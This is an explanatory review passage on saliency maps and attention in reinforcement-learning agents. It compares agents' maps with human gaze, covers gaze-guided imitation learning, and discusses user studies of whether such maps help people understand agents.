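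*STAR* (2026) computes this kind of sum in a vision-language-action model for robots. If $A^k(p)$ is the attention from the action to image token $p$ in layer $k$, the share on the object $\Omega_o$ is

$$M^k=\frac{\sum_{p\in\Omega_o}A^k(p)}{\sum_{p\in\Omega_{\text{img}}}A^k(p)},$$

where $\Omega_{\text{img}}$ contains all image tokens. *STAR* steers the robot by changing the model's hidden states while it runs. On the same input, the share of attention on the object stayed close to its original value, and the maps from three late layers looked much the same with and without the change. An object profile built from attention weights can therefore miss a change in the model's internal state, even when that change is meant to alter what the robot does.

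## Highlights compared with human gaze and tried on human observers

Some researchers compare an agent's highlights with where people look during the same game. Others show people the highlights and measure whether they understand the agent better. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares highlights with human gaze in six Atari games.

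### Saliency maps became more like human gaze during training

The gaze data come from Atari-HEAD, a set of eye-tracking recordings of expert players. At the normal 60 frames per second, players' eye movements are rushed and inaccurate, so the games ran almost frame by frame, which gave the players time to look.

Agents make mistakes that experts don't, so they reach situations that the recordings don't contain. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict human gaze from four consecutive frames. On recordings held back from training, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with the real gaze. The comparisons below use these predictions, not recorded gaze.

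The agents learned with PPO and had no built-in attention. Guo and colleagues trained five per game, made saliency maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, and averaged the five maps for each of 100 frames. They compared the average map $P$ with the predicted gaze $Q$ in two ways. The correlation coefficient (CC) treats a region that only the agent uses and a region that only people look at as equally serious differences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

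$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{P_i},$$

is large mainly when the agent's map leaves out a place where people look. Guo and colleagues wanted such a measure because people can keep track of objects without looking at them. However, both maps sum to one, so KL still penalizes extra regions indirectly. If people look at only one of four regions and the agent's map covers all four equally, KL is $\log 4=1.39$ instead of zero.

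The average CC rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. More than half of the final similarity was therefore present before training, because even a random network responds to conspicuous parts of the image. The trained agents' maps were far more similar to each other than to human gaze, with an average CC of 0.924 between agents that differed only in their random seed.

Similarity to gaze rose with the game score. Across ten stages of training, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.813 for CC and 0.790 for KL (with its sign reversed). These averages cover five games because the agents never scored in Montezuma's Revenge. Guo and colleagues call the correlations significant in all games, but their appendix gives $p=0.054$ for KL in Breakout and $p=0.056$ in Frostbite.

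Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that human-like attention improves play. In Breakout, the score correlated almost as well with the maps' similarity to simple image motion (0.641) as with their similarity to gaze (0.664). Comparing finished agents avoids this shared trend. Across agents trained with several other algorithms, the correlation between score and CC averaged 0.631 in five games, which is better evidence that good agents tend to have more human-like maps.

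Guo and colleagues also used gaze to diagnose failures, examining frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's maps resembled human gaze less than usual, which they interpret as a failure to attend to the right objects. In Ms Pacman and Seaquest, the maps resembled gaze more than usual, so they attribute the failures to the choice of action instead. But an enemy is usually close to the player just before a life is lost, so the agent's map and the gaze map may both concentrate on the same small area, regardless of what the agent has learned about enemies.

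### Why agreement with gaze is not faithfulness

A highlight that matches human gaze is plausible, but it is faithful only if it shows what the agent used, which may differ from what a person would look at. For example, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to read the right move from hint pixels, whereas a person playing Pong would watch the ball.

Suppose that people's gaze and two maps of such an agent are distributed as follows:

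| | Gaze | Faithful map | Map copied from gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Paddle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Hint pixels | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CC with gaze | – | −0.51 | 1.00 |
| KL from gaze | – | 1.89 | 0 |

The false map scores perfectly on both measures, and the faithful one scores poorly. Yet only the faithful map would show a person that the agent will fail once the hints disappear.

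A difference from human gaze doesn't necessarily mean that the agent uses a bad cue. In Seaquest, agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 or more attended to the oxygen bar, while people watched an approaching enemy. The oxygen bar matters to both, but people can remember its level and check it only occasionally. In this case, though, the more human-like map did accompany better play. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent attended to the enemy and scored 15 percent higher than with 0.99.

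### Training agents to look where people look

Guo and colleagues suggested using human attention to guide an agent's learning. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, did this with agents that learn by imitating people instead of from rewards. Such agents easily pick up misleading cues. For example, a driving agent trained on images that show the dashboard's brake light can learn to brake when the light is on, because it was on whenever the human driver braked.

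GABRIL adds the squared difference between the agent's activation map and a human gaze map to the usual imitation loss:

$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\phi(\psi(o_i))-g_i\rVert^2.$$

Here $o_i$ is one of $N$ images and $g_i$ is the gaze map, which has $M$ pixels. The map also includes fainter spots for where the person looked shortly before and after. The function $\psi$ represents the convolutional layers, and $\phi$ averages the absolute values of their output over all channels, applies a softmax, and enlarges the result to the image's size. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the gaze term. The agent doesn't need an eye tracker once it is trained.

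Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained eight agents per method and game. They repeated the training on a version of each game in which the screen also showed the previous action. People ignore this cue, but an imitator can score well in training by repeating the displayed action. The table gives the scores for four games.

| Game | Imitation only | With misleading cue | Gaze-guided | With misleading cue |
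|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 8,645.8 | 3,597.1 | 9,305.9 | 5,839.8 |
| Frostbite | 1,652.0 | 990.7 | 1,887.7 | 1,601.9 |
| Demon Attack | 733.9 | 263.2 | 1,122.7 | 436.7 |
| Phoenix | 2,897.6 | 1,638.4 | 3,781.4 | 2,006.9 |

Over all 15 games, gaze guidance raised the score by an average of 13.0 percent in the normal version and 27.1 percent with the misleading cue. (The 179 percent in the paper's abstract compares the gains of different methods and isn't a gain in score.) The cue lowered the ordinary imitators' scores by about 30 percent and the gaze-guided agents' scores by about 22 percent, when the ratios for each game are averaged. Gaze guidance therefore seems to have reduced reliance on the cue without removing it, though in Phoenix and Up'n Down the gaze-guided agents lost a larger share of their score than the ordinary imitators did.

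In the driving simulator CARLA, gaze guidance improved the driving score by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones. The comparison used one trained model per method. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also show two scenes in which the activation map marks a bicycle, oncoming cars and other things that matter for a turn. They conclude that their agent attends to causally relevant factors.

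The pictures can't support this conclusion, because the agent was directly trained to make its map resemble human gaze. A human-like map may therefore show only that the extra loss term worked. In an ordinary agent, some similarity to gaze develops without being a training target, so it is at least weak evidence about what the agent has learned.

GABRIL computes its map by averaging over the channels of the last convolutional layer, which allows such a mismatch. Suppose that layer has 64 channels and only one responds to the displayed action, with a value of 6.4. The average is 0.1, so the map can stay dark where the action is displayed, but the next layer can still use that channel to determine the agent's action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the agent would ignore misleading cues if people's gaze ignored them and the convolutional output could be fully recovered from the gaze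 map. They acknowledge that the second condition doesn't hold in practice, since the agent needs more information than the gaze map contains.

The scores with the misleading cue are much better evidence, because they come from what the agents did. To test the map itself, one could replace the displayed action with a random one and record whether a trained agent's next action changes. If it changes while the map stays dark where the action is displayed, the map fails to show something that influences the agent.

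A study of models that answer questions about images shows more clearly that human-like maps and good performance don't always go together. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) trained a model on human gaze, then repeated the training with the gaze recordings shuffled between images. Shuffling reduced the model's agreement with human gaze from 1.04 to 0.01 bits per fixation but hardly changed its accuracy (55.9 and 55.8 percent). A version trained without gaze data had an agreement of 0.71 bits, lower than the first model's, but answered 64.2 percent of the questions correctly. These models don't control anything, so the results may not apply to agents.

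### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

A faithful highlight is of little use if people can't interpret it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could, using 124 participants, mostly students, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank had to attack one of four objects each turn. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted the attack, then saw what the agent did along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

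One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. To make the maps, the experimenters altered one property of one object at a time, such as its health or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measured how far the agent's estimates moved. The reward bars split the value of each action into six kinds of expected reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends:

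$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c=1}^{6}Q_c(s,a).$$

The agent chose the action with the highest sum, so the bars show an exact breakdown of the numbers it compared, but not which objects those numbers came from.

The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither ($p=0.005$). Reward bars had a significant effect across the groups ($p=0.0123$), while the effect of saliency maps was weaker and could be due to chance ($p=0.0858$). Only eight participants noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the risk of harming its friends, and all eight had seen reward bars. Of the 15 participants who mentioned that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. The maps may have helped them notice this, but about half of all participants saw maps, so a split at least this favourable to the maps would occur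 by chance about 15 percent of the time.

Neither explanation reliably helped people predict the next attack. For three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations could apply simpler rules, such as assuming that the agent attacks the enemy with the lowest health. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of the experiment, reports that the combined explanation also demanded disproportionate mental effort.

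The experimenters had told participants that a saliency map is "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to understand, but it encourages people to interpret the map as if it showed human gaze. A person looks at one place at a time, usually for a reason, whereas the agent receives the whole screen at once. The map shows how sensitive the agent's estimates are to each object.

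### Which moments to show, and whether to add a map

In a second large study, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked whether saliency maps add anything to short videos of an agent. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One received the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it.

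The 133 participants, recruited online, saw five clips of each agent. For half of them, the clips came from randomly chosen moments. For the others, an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV chose the moments in which the decision mattered most, measured by the gap between the agent's best and second-best action values, while avoiding clips that looked alike. About half of each group also saw a saliency map in green over the video. The maps came from a selective form of relevance propagation.

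Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They also chose which of two agents should play for them, and earned a bonus if they picked the one with the higher score.

| Clips | Object score, no map | Object score, map | Right agent, no map | Right agent, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 | 54% | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 2.55 | 70% | 71% |

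Without maps, showing important moments significantly improved both results. Adding maps did not significantly improve any measure. Two differences came close to significance: the choice of agent after random clips ($p=0.062$) and the written descriptions after important clips ($p=0.088$). But Huber and colleagues ran nine tests of the maps' effect, so chance alone would produce about one result below 0.1 on average.

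With random clips, the maps may have made people worse at picking the important objects. The reported $p$-value of 0.965 comes from a one-sided test for improvement. A one-sided test for a decline would have given roughly 0.035, though this too is one result among several.

The scoring method may partly explain the poor results. Huber and colleagues decided beforehand which objects were important, based on each agent's reward. For the power-pill agent, participants gained a point for choosing the pills or Pacman and lost one for choosing any other object. But an agent rewarded for eating pills can still steer mainly by the walls and ghosts around it, and participants who correctly read this from a faithful map would have lost points. The maps did help people notice that the agents mostly used the area around Pacman, and the written descriptions captured this better than the list of objects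 did.

Many participants also didn't use the maps or misread them. When they explained their answers about strategy, fewer than a third of their explanations, on average, mentioned the green areas. In pilot studies, some people preferred an agent whose map was spread over the screen because it seemed to consider more information, though it hadn't yet learned what was important. Participants with some training in AI chose the right agent more often with maps than without, but only 17 of them did that task.

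A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), replaced the saliency maps with reward bars, partly because the bars come from the agent's own computation, while the maps are post-hoc. Built-in attention would avoid the objection to post-hoc maps, but people could misread a diffuse attention map in the same way.

Neither user study gave any group false maps, such as maps from a different agent, so the studies can't show whether the information in the maps helped people or any plausible picture would have helped as much. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier experiment with Pacman, asked people whether a map belonged to the video they had just watched, and they could usually tell. But they could do this as long as the map showed the same objects as the video,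 even if the agent had not used those objects.

The hint-pixel agents would allow a stricter study, because the experimenter knows what they use. Greydanus and colleagues showed saliency maps of such agents to people without AI training, and Anderson and colleagues cite the results as evidence that maps help when an agent relies on the wrong part of its input. The stricter study could give one group the faithful maps and another group maps copied from human gaze, then ask both groups whether the agent would still play well without the hints. If the second group trusts the agent more, the plausible gaze maps have misled them.
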